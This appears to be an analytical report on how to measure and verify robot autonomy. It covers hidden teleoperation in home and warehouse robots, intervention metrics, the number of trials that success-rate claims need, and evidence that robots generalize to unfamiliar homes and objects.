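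It is harder to decide whether a robot counts as autonomous in a kitchen than on the road. If a remote worker tells a car that it may pass a parked truck, the car still has to do all the steering. When a robot picks up a wet bowl, the hard part may be deciding where to grip it, and a worker who marks the spot with one click has done much of the difficult work without moving the robot. This problem dates back to at least 2009, when a research group called Readybot revealed that its cleaning robot requested a human supervisor for tricky jobs such as opening a cabinet door. The supervisor selected or refined one of several pieces of prepared code, according to MIT Technology Review's *Teleoperated Design Revealed for Assistant Robots* (2009). The article calls these supervisors teleoperators, although picking a piece of code is closer to giving advice than to moving the arm.

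### What the definitions leave open

ISO 8373, the international standard vocabulary for robotics, defines autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention. This definition excludes the hug, and probably the welding arm if it senses nothing. It doesn't specify who chooses the intended tasks or how long the robot must go without help. If a maker lists only fetching and carrying as intended tasks, its robot can meet the definition even if a person operates it remotely to do all the laundry. The standard also treats autonomy as a matter of degree and sets no minimum for calling a robot autonomous.

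Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS), a framework from the US standards agency NIST, is meant to measure how autonomous a machine is. It rates the machine on the complexity of its mission, the difficulty of its environment and its independence from people. A robot vacuum cleaner that runs for months alone rates higher on independence than a kitchen robot that needs help once a week, but it isn't more impressive, because it rates much lower on mission complexity. ALFUS doesn't specify how to weight the three ratings against each other or which rating counts as "autonomous", so someone who writes "autonomous as defined by ALFUS" into a question still has to choose the threshold.

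Epoch AI's working definition covers systems that can perceive their environment, make decisions and act without human control. It excludes scripted and teleoperated routines, and therefore most industrial robots. Yet Epoch AI gives its highest rating, production deployment, to a task whose main example is a robot that sometimes calls a person for help. Its reviewers evidently accepted some human help, but the definition doesn't include a limit on it.

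### Robots that work alone by default

The robot in that example is Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that picks items from storage pods and stows them into compartments at close to human speed. A person intervenes in the rare cases when it can't handle an item. Without a figure for "rare", a forecaster can't tell whether it means one item in a hundred or one in ten thousand. Vulcan works in a zone without people, in a warehouse that Amazon can arrange to suit it, and both conditions probably reduce how often it needs help.

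*NEO*, 1X's product page for its home robot, states that "NEO works autonomously by default." For a chore the robot doesn't know, the owner can schedule a 1X employee to "guide it" or "remotely supervise its actions", which 1X calls Expert Mode. SMARTmania reports that the expert controls the robot's movements through a virtual-reality headset, which is teleoperation, although 1X's wording suggests advice. Owners can also steer NEO themselves from anywhere, using an app and their own headset.

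The default covers less than it may seem to. In the launch announcement, *NEO Home Robot*, Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) list laundry folding and shelf organizing among NEO's chores, but they promise only opening doors for guests, fetching items and turning off lights from the first day. Børnich, who runs 1X, has since said that NEO will do most tasks autonomously later in 2026, though not very well at first, according to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*.

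1X (2026) announced in April that its Californian factory had begun full-scale production. The first robots would go to its own laboratory and internal home testing, and customer shipments were planned for later in the year. In September Understanding AI (2026) reported that 1X still aimed to get into homes by the end of 2026. The newsletter expected home deployments in general to be quite limited, and some of them to rely heavily on teleoperation. In November SMARTmania still described the first owners in the future tense, and put deliveries outside the United States in 2027 at the earliest. None of these reports establishes that a paying customer has a NEO at home.

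Isaac 1, from Weave Robotics, is a $7,999 wheeled robot with claws. According to The Gadgeteer, its two main routines are Laundry Flow, which finds, folds and puts away clothes, and Daily Reset, which makes beds and clears up toys, shoes and clutter. The blogger Manton Reece quotes Weave's FAQ, which promises autonomy by default "with teleoperation assistance when needed to guarantee we complete tasks." This guarantee helps customers, but if operators finish whatever the robot can't, a forecaster can't tell from a basket of folded shirts what the robot's control policy did.

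Weave's earlier Isaac 0, a stationary laundry-folding robot, also used "a blend of autonomy and teleoperation," New Atlas reported. According to The Next Web's *Weave’s $7,999 Isaac 1 bets home robots don’t need legs or fingers*, Weave planned to start delivering Isaac 1 in California in September 2026 and in the rest of the United States in 2027. DeGeurin's December article lists a Weave robot as on sale but gives no figure for how often operators step in.

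Loki Robotics is more direct about its operators, writing on its recruitment page that it combines "end-to-end learning with teleoperation" to get robots into use quickly. The company claims to have run eight-hour shifts on campuses and in corporate buildings for more than six months, but it told Epoch AI's readers little about performance except that many edge cases needed teleoperation. In August 2026 it was still advertising for someone to operate the robot every day, in test setups and real-world environments (Loki Robotics, *VR Robot Operator (Zürich, 60-100%)*, 2026). The advertisement shows that people were still part of the operation, but not how much of a normal cleaning shift the operator covers.

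The amount of help can also change from week to week. The Swiss company Embodied AI (2026) starts its factory robot AIR on each new job under an operator's control. The company claims that AIR typically learns the job within a month, after which the operator covers only unfamiliar situations. The same robot could therefore fail a test of autonomy in its first week on a job and pass in its sixth, so a question should specify when the robot is tested.

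### Measuring the help

Suppose a household robot does 100 tasks of 20 minutes each, or 2,000 minutes of work. In 60 of the tasks it gets stuck once, and an operator takes over for 1 minute and 40 seconds. The operator is in control for a total of 100 minutes, so the robot works alone 95% of the time but needs help in 60% of its tasks.

A second robot does the same 100 tasks. It finishes 95 alone but can't do the other five, so an operator does them from start to finish. This also comes to 100 minutes.

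| Measure | First robot | Second robot |
|---|---|---|
| Working time without human control | 95% | 95% |
| Tasks finished without help | 40% | 95% |
| Interventions per working hour | 1.8 | 0.15 |
| Robots per operator, at most | 20 | 20 |

Both makers could truthfully advertise their robots as "95% autonomous". A question that requires 90% of working time without help would resolve YES for both robots, but one that requires 90% of tasks without help would resolve YES only for the second, and by a wide margin.

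The share of working time also rewards slowness. If the first robot slowed to 40 minutes per task and needed the same 100 minutes of help, its share would rise to 97.5% and its interventions per hour would halve, even though it had become a worse robot.

Counting tasks avoids this problem, but the result depends on how a task is defined. Suppose the first robot's difficulties arrive at random, so that it has a 40% chance of working for any 20 minutes without help. If the question counts each five-minute stage as a task, the robot finishes about 80% of its tasks without help (0.4 to the power of ¼). If three 20-minute chores in one evening count as a single task, it finishes about 6% (0.4³). A maker that defines a task after seeing the data can therefore choose which rate to report.

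Robots per operator is the figure most closely tied to the economics. Sacra's *Human Intervention Powers Humanoid Autonomy*, an analyst's summary of an interview with the head of the humanoid company Foundation, notes that one fully teleoperated robot on three shifts can require three operators. Weave has a milder version of this problem. Its labor costs rise with the number of interventions per task, according to Sacra's *Weave Robotics*. 1X claims to have sold out its first year's capacity of over 10,000 NEO robots. If 10,000 owners each booked one hour of Expert Mode a week, the company would need 250 experts working 40-hour weeks with no breaks between sessions.

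The limit of 20 robots per operator in the table is also too generous, because two robots can get stuck at once. Even with ten robots, each needing help 5% of the time, when one gets stuck there is a 37% chance that at least one of the other nine also needs the operator. A company can run more robots per operator by letting them wait, so the ratio is hard to interpret without knowing how long they wait.

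All these measures need a log, which the robot's maker usually keeps. The log has to record when each intervention started and ended, and what the person did. It also needs a rule for marginal cases. If the owner calls out "not that cupboard", for example, a strict reader would count an intervention, while a lenient one would treat the remark as part of the instruction.

NEO's owner can get some independent evidence of whether a person is controlling it. SMARTmania reports that an expert can connect only after the owner schedules the session and lets them in, and that the lit rings on the robot's head change color while somebody is in control. An owner could therefore count these sessions and compare the total with 1X's. A tester could also cut the robot's network connection. 1X says that NEO's built-in computer can run its perception and decision-making, so a NEO that cleared the table offline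 would be strong evidence against a remote operator. Failure would be weaker evidence for one, since some software may need the network for other reasons.

### Does any help disqualify the robot?

Reece thinks the limit should be zero, at least for homes. He writes that a robot isn't ready if it can't work "fully autonomously, private to the home." Privacy is a good reason to set the limit at zero, because even a stranger who looks through the robot's cameras only once a month sees inside the home. A limit of zero is also harder to game, because nobody has to argue over whether an operator's click on a bowl was a large or a small intervention.

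One argument for counting a robot that receives help as autonomous is that people ask for help too, but this works much better for advice than for control. A new cleaner who asks where the pans go still puts them away, whereas an operator who takes over a robot's arms does the job for it. *Teleoperation is Always the Butt of the Joke*, a blog essay, objects that anything short of full autonomy is seen as cheating, and points out that remote surgery is valuable because a person is in control. That defends teleoperation as a technology, which few people dispute, but it doesn't make a teleoperated robot autonomous.

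For a forecast about what policies can do, the strict rule seems right as long as it applies to each trial separately. "Will a robot load a dishwasher with no human input after the instruction?" is a clear question about one run, and an operator's help would defeat its purpose. The same rule is unreasonable over a whole year, because a robot that finishes 99.5% of its evening jobs without help has only about a 16% chance of getting through 365 evenings without an intervention. It is better to count any trial with help as a failure and set a required success rate.

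A forecasting question about useful products should allow some human help. Vulcan handles real goods in a warehouse but would fail a rule of zero interventions, and a question about commercial adoption that excluded it would miss much of what the forecaster wanted to know. Such a question can allow remote assistance up to a stated number of requests per 100 tasks and set a separate, lower limit for teleoperation.

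Forecasts about jobs need another measure, human minutes per completed task, including the operator's, because remote control can shift work to someone elsewhere without eliminating it. DigiconAsia's *Academic report reveals hidden human labor in humanoid-robot demos* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review investigation, mentions Filipino staff who remotely supervise robots in Japanese convenience stores for a few hundred dollars a month. A Japanese shop may need fewer workers while the total amount of human work falls much less. Both robots in the table need one human minute per 20-minute task. In the Journal's dishwasher test, NEO's operator probably spent longer loading the few dishes than it would have taken to load them by hand.

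## How many trials does a claim of reliability need?

Even if a question counts every trial with human help as a failure and sets a required success rate, someone still has to measure the robot's actual rate. Suppose a company announces that its robot loaded a dishwasher in 19 of 20 trials, or 95%. A robot that really succeeds 80% of the time would do at least that well in about 7% of such tests. Twenty trials therefore can't reliably distinguish an 80% robot from a 95% one, even though the first fails four times as often. The measured rate also depends on what the company counted as a success.

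### What a success rate leaves out

Much of the current debate about reporting goes back to *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), in which Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues complained that robotics papers commonly give a success rate with little or no information about the number of runs, the starting conditions or the definition of success. Three of them once watched a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink. It emptied the cup, hesitated above the table for a few seconds, put the cup down and tipped it over. Two considered this a failure and the third a success.

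They recommend writing a detailed definition of success before the trials start, such as one requiring the robot to pour out all the ice and put the cup back without tipping it over. The person who designed the behavior should write the definition and somebody else should score the trials, because a fresh reader notices the gaps. For a dishwasher, the definition would have to cover a chipped plate, a bowl that lands the wrong way up and a machine that nobody starts. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Physical AI*. A robot told to wash a cup can make every movement correctly and still leave the cup dirty, so cleanliness needs its own test.

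Small changes in the definition of success can greatly change the measured success rate. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, surveyed 113 papers on robots with multi-fingered hands and found 98 that state a success criterion, no two of them the same. For a successful grasp, one paper requires the hand to hold the object 10 centimeters above the table for 20 seconds, while another accepts half a second in simulation. Results for a system called DexTrack are reported under two sets of thresholds, and switching between them can change the success rate by nearly 20 percentage points on identical runs.

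A time limit also belongs in the definition. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025), a Toyota Research Institute study, found that the team's robots turned a mug right side up more often in the laboratory than in simulation. The simulation stopped each trial after a fixed time, but in the laboratory a person decided when to give up. When the team applied the simulation's time limit to the laboratory recordings, the success rate fell to a level similar to the simulation's.

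Starting conditions matter at least as much. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested two shirt-folding policies from the same five arrangements of shirt and table, and the policies succeeded in 72% and 80% of trials. Both always succeeded from three of the arrangements and mostly failed from a fourth, so anyone choosing the arrangements could have made either policy look better. After the laboratory was reorganized, a policy that had succeeded in 13 of 20 trials failed all eight repeats from the same arrangements. If its true success rate had still been 65%, the chance of eight straight failures would have been one in 4,400, so something in the room had changed, though a person might not have noticed it.

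The choice of which trials to count can distort a success rate just as much. Suppose a robot succeeds in 76 of 100 trials, and its maker drops 20 of the failures because a camera disconnected or somebody had to step in. The maker can then report 95%, or 76 of 80. Abuelsamen gives the example of Frau-Alfaro and colleagues' simulated handover between two robot hands, which people often cite as 94% successful. That figure includes runs in which the simulator failed to resolve a collision and the object passed through the giver's hand.

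Success rates also ignore partial completions. In a pancake test by Kress-Gazit and colleagues, one policy succeeded in only 4 of 23 trials, but it picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake in all 23. It usually failed afterwards, when it had to lift the pancake. Success rates can also hide mistakes in successful runs. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated runs that met the success definition even though the robot had handled the wrong object. A resolver who looks only at the final state of a dishwasher could miss that the robot had put the cat's bowl in by mistake and taken it out again.

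The 2024 recommendations set no minimum number of trials, and more recent work focuses on that gap. Abuelsamen found that 19 of the 89 papers with real-robot experiments omit the number of trials. Among the 39 that give a count for each task or condition, the most common count is 10. Newer papers report the count slightly more often, but it hasn't grown since 2024. He proposes about 100 trials for any single success rate, which gives a margin of roughly ten percentage points either way. For example, a reported 80% would have a 95% interval from 71% to 87%. Nobody has yet run his full protocol.

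### A run without failures

Makers like to announce that a robot did something 20 times without a mistake, and for this case the mathematics is simple. If each trial succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then n trials all succeed with probability pⁿ. A low p makes a perfect run unlikely. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of p at which a perfect run would happen only 5% of the time:

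pⁿ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n).

For 20 successes in 20 trials, this gives 86.1%. A robot with a lower success rate would have less than a 5% chance of a perfect run. The probability that the robot's true success rate is above 86.1% isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how plausible such a rate was before the trials.

Solving the formula for n gives the number of trials without a failure that a claim needs, n = ln 0.05 / ln p, rounded up. The last column below assumes four minutes per trial, the length of Figure's January kitchen run, and excludes reset time.

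| Success rate to support | Perfect trials, one-sided bound | Perfect trials, two-sided interval | Robot time, one-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 36 | 2 hours |
| 95% | 59 | 72 | 4 hours |
| 99% | 299 | 368 | 20 hours |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 3,688 | 200 hours |

Dividing three by the failure rate you want to rule out gives the approximate number of trials needed. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, therefore requires ten times as many trials.

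The two-sided column uses a 95% interval that divides the 5% chance of error equally between its two ends. Its lower end is therefore the value of p for which pⁿ = 0.025, and 20 successes in 20 trials support a claim of only 83.2%. Both conventions are correct, but the one-sided bound suits a question about whether a robot reaches "at least 90%", because only the lower limit matters there. Thirty perfect trials are enough to pass a 90% test under the one-sided rule but not under the two-sided one, so a question should specify which applies.

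Both calculations are special cases of the Clopper-Pearson method, which NVIDIA uses in a developer blog post to examine whether a policy that succeeds in nine of ten trials really has a 90% success rate. The two-sided interval for nine successes in ten trials runs from 55.5% to 99.7%, so the test provides very little information about the true rate. A single failure raises the number of trials needed from 29 to 46 for a claim of 90% reliability, from 59 to 93 for 95%, and from 299 to 473 for 99%.

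Epoch AI thinks a robot that folds laundry and cleans with more than 90% reliability could open a large consumer market even at around $20,000. A company could run enough trials in an afternoon to support a claim of 90% reliability on one chore. Supporting a claim of 99.9% requires 2,995 trials without a failure, which would take a household more than eight years at one dishwasher load each evening. A warehouse picking arm that handles an item every ten seconds gets through that many picks in little more than eight hours. Epoch AI puts the reliability of such deployments above 99% and possibly at 99.9%, but it bases this estimate on interviews with roboticists, not published logs.

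The formula assumes that trials are independent and that the tester fixed n in advance. But 59 runs with the same plates in the same kitchen may repeat one easy problem 59 times, so repeated trials in a single home reveal little about other homes. And a robot with an 85% success rate will eventually manage 29 successes in a row if its maker keeps testing, after about 740 trials on average. Publishing only that streak is as misleading as publishing only the best take. The criteria should therefore specify the number of trials before testing starts and count all of them.

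### Telling 60% from 70%

Some forecasting questions ask whether one robot is better than another, or whether this year's model has improved on last year's. These comparisons need far more trials than most people expect. If one policy succeeds 60% of the time and another 70%, and each gets 20 trials, the worse policy will score higher about one time in five.

Measured success rates are noisy. If two policies have true success rates of 60% and 70%, and each gets n trials, the difference between their measured rates has a standard error of √[(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3)/n], or √(0.45/n). At n = 20, that is 15 percentage points, which is larger than the 10-point gap itself. By convention, a test should have at most a 5% chance of a false alarm when the policies are equal and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. To meet both standards, the gap must be about 2.8 standard errors wide, which takes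 about 353 trials per policy. The usual formula includes a small correction that raises this to 356 per policy, or 712 in total. Detecting a 20-point gap, between 50% and 70%, takes only 93 per policy.

Matching the trials can reduce the number needed to compare two policies. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend laying a picture of the intended scene over the live camera image, so that the tester can put every object back where it was, and alternating the policies within one session without telling the tester which is running. Each starting arrangement then produces a pair of results, and easy or hard arrangements affect both policies alike. Abuelsamen calculates that 57 pairs can distinguish a 50% success rate from a 70% one if the two policies get different results in 30% of pairs. The same formula gives about 234 pairs for 60% and 70%. He assumed the 30% because the papers he surveyed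 don't report how often two policies' results differ.

A sequential test saves more by letting the tester stop once the evidence is strong enough. Testers can't do this with an ordinary test, because checking the result after every trial and stopping at the first "significant" one produces too many false alarms. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, describe a method that allows for repeated checking. It starts with an evidence score of 1 and, after each pair of trials, multiplies the score by

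1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀),

where r₁ and r₀ are the results of the new and old policies on a scale from 0 to 1, and ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that the method chooses from the earlier trials. If the new policy is no better than the old one, the score has no tendency to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The tester can therefore look after every pair and declare the new policy better as soon as the score gets there. With ξ fixed at 0.5, eight wins and no losses would be enough, since 1.5⁸ is about 25.6.

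When trials are scored only as success or failure, a pair in which both policies fail leaves the score unchanged, even if one policy loaded nine plates and the other never moved. Graded scores, which give credit for each completed stage, make those pairs informative. Snyder and colleagues report needing up to 70% fewer trials than standard fixed-size tests and up to 50% fewer than the best sequential tests for success-or-failure results. According to Abuelsamen, one of their comparisons needed 80 trials to establish a gap from successes and failures, but 18 with a continuous score. These are favorable cases, and the saving depends on how much the policies differ.

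Graded scores are much better for comparing policies on the same task than for setting a resolution threshold. In simulated tests by Yang and colleagues, a policy called π0.5 succeeded in 29.7% of simple tasks and 13.5% of complex ones. Its average graded score was 0.39 on the simple tasks and 0.44 on the complex ones, so it scored higher on the tasks it completed less than half as often. Someone who needs a task finished would probably prefer the success rate to a score that gives credit for partial completion.

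Simulation makes it easy to run hundreds of trials, but the results can be badly wrong for a particular robot. Abuelsamen cites AutoEval, an automated testing system, in which one policy succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated trials and 47 of 50 real ones on the same task. Real trials can also require little human labor. AutoEval ran about 850 in 24 hours with three human interventions, though it used a simple gripper arm and nothing had to be washed between trials.

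### The Toyota Research Institute's 1,800 trials

The Toyota Research Institute study is an example of a careful comparison. The team tested whether it helps to train a policy on many tasks before specializing it in one. They trained a model on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations covering more than 500 of their own tasks as well as public data, and then trained it further on each test task. For each task, they compared this model with policies trained from scratch on that task alone.

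The TRI LBM Team ran 1,800 real-world trials on tabletop stations with two robot arms, 50 for each combination of task, policy and condition. Three of the eight tasks were short ones from the original training data. The other five were new and long, such as setting a breakfast table or coring and slicing an apple, which included unsheathing the knife, wiping it and putting it away. For each starting arrangement, the team ran all the policies in random order, and the testers didn't know which one was controlling the robot. The scorers were trained and used a written list of questions, but when other staff rechecked about 27% of a larger set of nearly 2,700 trials, they disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.31% of the trials they rechecked.

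Under normal conditions, the broadly trained policies succeeded significantly more often than policies trained from scratch on two of the three familiar tasks and two of the five new ones. When the team scored completed stages instead, the broadly trained policies did better on four of the five new tasks. On the breakfast table task, the policy trained from scratch never succeeded, and the broadly trained one did better with only 15% of the task's training demonstrations. The team concludes that broad training cuts the data a new task needs by a factor of three to five.

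This is strong evidence for the comparison. The institute tested its own models, but it blinded its testers, and the study's public data files give the outcome of every trial, so outsiders can redo the statistics. However, the results apply only to the particular policies tested and don't measure how much retraining would change them. The team also found a data-processing error after the trials and judged the real-world tests too expensive to repeat. A smaller check in simulation suggested that the error made little difference under normal conditions, and that the corrected model did better under changed ones.

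The study provides much weaker evidence about how reliable robots are. The team deliberately made the tasks hard, aiming for success rates around 50%, because differences are easiest to see there. They warn that anyone could raise or lower the absolute rates by changing the difficulty. A forecaster who quotes one of these rates as "the state of robotics in 2025" would mistake the testers' choice of difficulty for a measure of the field. Fifty trials would also have been too few to show high reliability, since even 50 successes out of 50 support a claim of only 94.2% reliability.

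### Many steps, one chore

A robot that succeeds at each step 95% of the time will finish a ten-step chore about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), if step failures are independent and the robot can't recover from them. To finish the whole chore 95% of the time, it needs to succeed at each step about 99.5% of the time.

A company might therefore publish a success rate per step or per grasp, which sounds much better than the rate for the whole chore. Supporting a claim of 99.5% per step takes nearly 600 perfect attempts. Testing the steps separately saves no work, because 59 perfect runs of a ten-step chore already include 590 steps. Separate tests also miss errors carried over from earlier steps, because a tester who sets up the fifth step by hand puts the plate where it should be, while in a real run the plate is wherever the fourth step left it.

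A robot that can recover from errors is more likely to finish the chore. If it detects each failed step and gets one more try with the same 95% chance of success, its success rate rises to 99.75% per step and 97.5% for the whole chore. But some failures don't allow a second try, such as dropping a glass that smashes.

Failures also tend to cluster at one difficult step. The pancake policy that completed the task in 4 of 23 trials succeeded every time with the spatulas and the flip, and nearly all its failures came from lifting the pancake. Averaging the success rates of its steps would overstate how often it completed the task. For a question about chores, the success rate should cover the whole chore, from the instruction to the final state.

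### Napkins, towels and time between failures

For a robot that works all day, the time between failures may matter more than the success rate. If each task takes time t and succeeds with probability p, the average working time between failures is t/(1 − p). In DYNA Robotics' 24-hour run, the robot folded 850 napkins, or one every 1.7 minutes. Its 99.4% success rate means about five failures, or one every five hours or so. At the same success rate, a robot that loads one dishwasher each evening would average more than five months between failures.

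The run supports a high success rate in narrow conditions. If five of 850 napkins failed independently, the one-sided lower bound on the success rate is about 98.8%. Epoch AI reports that the robot worked at roughly 60% of human speed but doesn't say who judged the napkins or how good a fold had to be, so the success figure presumably comes from DYNA. The run covered one kind of item in one long session, and the robot could do worse on the next thousand napkins if the light or the fabric changed.

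The run also had no interventions, which is evidence about how often the robot gets stuck. Someone can refold a bad napkin in a few seconds, but a stuck robot stops working until a person arrives. If stoppages happen at random with an average of T hours between them, the chance of a clean 24 hours is e^(−24/T), which is about 5% when T = 8. So a full day without help supports only the claim that this robot needs help less than once every eight hours on average. By the same standard, a company needs three weeks without an intervention to support a claim of "less than once a week".

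According to Epoch AI, DYNA's robot folded more than 200,000 towels in three months for ten commercial clients of Monster Laundry, with a 99% quality acceptance rate. A single machine would have had to fold a towel every 40 seconds, day and night, to do this. That is more than twice the pace of the napkin run, so DYNA probably used several machines or a much faster model.

With 200,000 towels, chance error in the 99% acceptance rate is a few hundredths of a percentage point. The rate implies about 2,000 rejected towels, or some 22 a day, but it covers only towels that reached inspection. Epoch AI doesn't report how often employees intervened during these three months, so a towel that an employee untangled halfway through could still have passed. The deployment is good evidence that robots can fold uniform towels well enough for paying customers, but to settle a question about autonomous folding,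 a resolver would also need to know how many of the 200,000 towels a person had helped with.

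## What shows that a robot works in places and with objects it has not seen?

Folding 200,000 towels in a commercial laundry is strong evidence that a robot can fold towels there, but almost no evidence that it can fold a duvet cover in somebody's spare room. To predict how it will do in the spare room, a forecaster needs trials with something that was missing from the robot's training data, and how useful those trials are depends heavily on what was missing.

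### One dishwasher, four kinds of novelty

If a robot has learned to load one dishwasher in one kitchen with one set of dishes, the smallest change it can face is a new arrangement of the same objects. For example, a bowl might cover the forks, or the lower rack might be nearly full. The robot has handled every object before, but it may never have had to slide a plate between two others.

Then the owner buys new mugs, which are new objects of a known kind. The robot will probably still identify them as mugs, but Gao and colleagues point out that recognizing a new cup is not enough to work out how to grip it. The handle may be too thick for the gripper, or the mug may be too tall for the upper rack.

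A new building changes far more at once. The dishwasher door has a different handle, the prongs in the rack are closer together and the counter is higher. The robot also has to find the dishwasher, which may be behind a panel that matches the cabinets. A new kitchen usually also has new dishes in new arrangements, so when the robot fails there, a tester can't easily tell which change caused the failure.

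Loading a dishwasher is a new task for a robot that has never loaded one, even if it has put dishes in a sink and opened an oven. The robot has to combine those skills in an order that does not appear in any of its training demonstrations.

These kinds can't be reliably ranked by difficulty. Epoch AI suspects that moving to a new location may be easier than coping with unfamiliar states of objects, such as varying amounts of food residue or a nearly full dishwasher. For example, a robot that can load an empty dishwasher in many unfamiliar kitchens might still fail to fit the last few plates into a nearly full one in the kitchen where it trained.

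### π0.5 in three unfamiliar homes

Physical Intelligence has published detailed tests of robots in buildings that were new to them. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that receives camera images and an instruction such as "place the dishes in the sink". The model chooses the next step in words ("pick up the cup") and then turns that step into movements. The company recorded about 400 hours of wheeled, two-armed robots doing chores in about 100 homes, but 97.6% of the examples in the first phase of training came from other sources, including fixed robot arms, laboratory tasks and captioned pictures from the web.

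The most realistic test took place in three real homes that were not in the training data. The robots had to put an item in a drawer, clothes in a laundry basket and dishes in a sink, with ten trials per task in each home. Nobody coached the robots, and most tasks took two to five minutes. The training data included all three tasks, so the test covered new homes and objects but not new tasks.

Black and colleagues write that the robot succeeded consistently, but they awarded points for completed stages rather than measuring a success rate. In the sink task, the robot had four dishes to move and earned one point for picking up each dish and another for placing it in the sink. It would score 50% if it picked up all four and dropped them on the floor, and 75% if it put three in the sink and never touched the fourth. The team also excluded trials it had cancelled because of robot failures, lack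 of time or other causes. If every trial had counted, at least the robot failures would have lowered the score.

A more informative experiment tested whether training in more homes helps. The team trained versions of the model on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, keeping the number of distinct samples the same so that any improvement would come from variety rather than volume. It then tested them in mock kitchens and bedrooms that were not in their training data. Scores generally rose with the number of locations. The 104-location version did about as well as a control version trained on data from the test rooms themselves.

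That comparison is good evidence of generalization. If recordings from the test rooms barely help, the robot's remaining mistakes are probably not due to the rooms being unfamiliar. It isn't evidence of reliability, though, because a robot can generalize well and still fail 40% of the time everywhere, including in its own laboratory.

Black and colleagues tested new objects separately. They put five objects on a counter and asked the robot to move one of them, which they placed farther away than the others so that a robot ignoring the instruction would choose correctly only about 20% of the time. Some objects were new examples of familiar kinds, such as scissors and cups. Others belonged to kinds absent from the robot training data, including a funnel, a pill bottle and safety goggles. The robot improved on both groups as the number of training locations grew, but faster on the familiar kinds.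 When the team left out the web data, performance dropped most noticeably on the unfamiliar kinds, presumably because the model had learned what a funnel looks like from pictures.

In some places, the robot could not work unfamiliar drawer handles, and some cabinets were physically hard for it to open. Its arm sometimes blocked its view of a spill, and it sometimes opened and closed a drawer several times while putting things away.

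### Fifty items in one new home

According to Epoch AI, the successor model, π0.6, can fold 50 new items in a new home. Epoch AI doesn't report how many attempts this took or how good the folds were. It also gives Physical Intelligence's success rates for laundry, 95% on T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans, but doesn't say whether either was measured in the new home.

Physical Intelligence also developed a version that learns from practice. *π*0.6* (2025) claims that this version can fold laundry in real homes. For each task, the company records what the robot does on its own and how people correct it, then trains the model on the results. On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the work completed in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate.

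This is a sensible way to improve a robot, but if the robot practises in the home where it will be tested, that home is no longer new to it by the time of the test. "Folds laundry in a real home" is therefore a weaker claim than "folds laundry in a home it has never been in", and readers could easily take the first to mean the second in a press release.

### Coaching a robot through an air fryer

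In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) asked a robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, empty an air fryer and toast a bagel. Their robot data contained no examples of these tasks, although similar appliances appeared in recordings of people and in datasets from outside the company.

Simple requests worked for some short new tasks, such as pushing down the plunger of a French press or wiping a pair of headphones, but not for tasks that could last five minutes and involve several stages. For those, a person coached the robot aloud, one step at a time, with instructions such as "open the air fryer" and "pick up the sweet potato", and the robot worked out the movements for each step. Earlier models did very poorly even with coaching, because they couldn't follow the instructions well enough.

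The team then used the coaching sessions to train a second policy that gives the instructions in place of the person. Across five tasks, the robot performed roughly as well with this policy as with a live coach. The training required no new teleoperation data, which could save a lot of work if the result holds elsewhere.

Neither set of trials would count under a question that forbids both help during the trial and prior training on the task. In the coached trials, the task was new but a person helped throughout, and each instruction counts as an intervention. The system did the later trials without help, after it had trained on sessions of the same task.

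Ai and colleagues gave a total of four points for opening the air fryer, picking up the sweet potato, putting it in and closing the air fryer. They describe the task as cooking a sweet potato, but a robot could get full marks without switching the machine on. The robot that emptied the air fryer handled eight fake fries. The paper plots the scores for these tasks but doesn't state how many trials produced them.

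Ai and colleagues report success rates that are often above 90% on tasks from the training data and between 60% and 80% on unseen tasks or unseen combinations of task and robot, so novelty at least doubled the failure rate. In one unseen combination, the robot folded shirts with a pair of large industrial arms for which the team had no folding data, and it succeeded 80% of the time. Ten experienced teleoperators, who had never folded a shirt with those arms either, succeeded 80.6% of the time. The paper reports 30 trials for the teleoperators, but no whole number of successes out of 30 gives 80.6%, so either the count or the rate must be slightly off. The comparison suggests that some of the robot's failures came from awkward hardware, because skilled people using the same arms failed about as often.

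### What has changed since Epoch AI's review

Epoch AI concluded in February 2026 that companies rarely demonstrate generalization, which it calls transfer, and that nobody should assume it unless a test shows it. Most of the demos it reviewed involved robots tuned for one task in one setting. It made exceptions for folding laundry and tidying bedrooms, largely because of the models π0.5 and π0.6. DYNA Robotics had also shown its robot folding laundry in an office lobby, a parking lot and an exhibition hall. The robot handled clothes it hadn't encountered before, but apparently no new types of clothing.

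The evidence for kitchens was thinner. Physical Intelligence claimed that it had filmed some of its kitchen demos in homes that were not in the training data, but it made no such claim for its demo of a robot scrubbing a greasy pan. Apart from dishwashers, robots had done only small tasks with appliances, such as closing a microwave door.

Two later tests were broader in some respects. The π0.7 paper (Ai and colleagues, April 2026) added air fryers and a toaster oven, and tested whether the robot could follow sequences of three to six instructions in four unseen kitchens and two unseen bedrooms. The paper reports a high success rate for individual instructions, but the rate for whole sequences would be lower. For example, a robot that succeeds at 90% of instructions would complete five in a row about 59% of the time if errors are independent. In September, Figure reported its 56% success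 rate for whole tasks in 30 homes, ten times as many as in the π0.5 test.

There is now some evidence of generalization for tasks other than laundry and tidying, but Epoch AI's advice still seems right for any particular chore. Neither result establishes that a robot can load a half-full dishwasher in an unfamiliar kitchen, and a forecaster shouldn't infer that from a task involving a sweet potato.

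### Why "unseen" is hard to check

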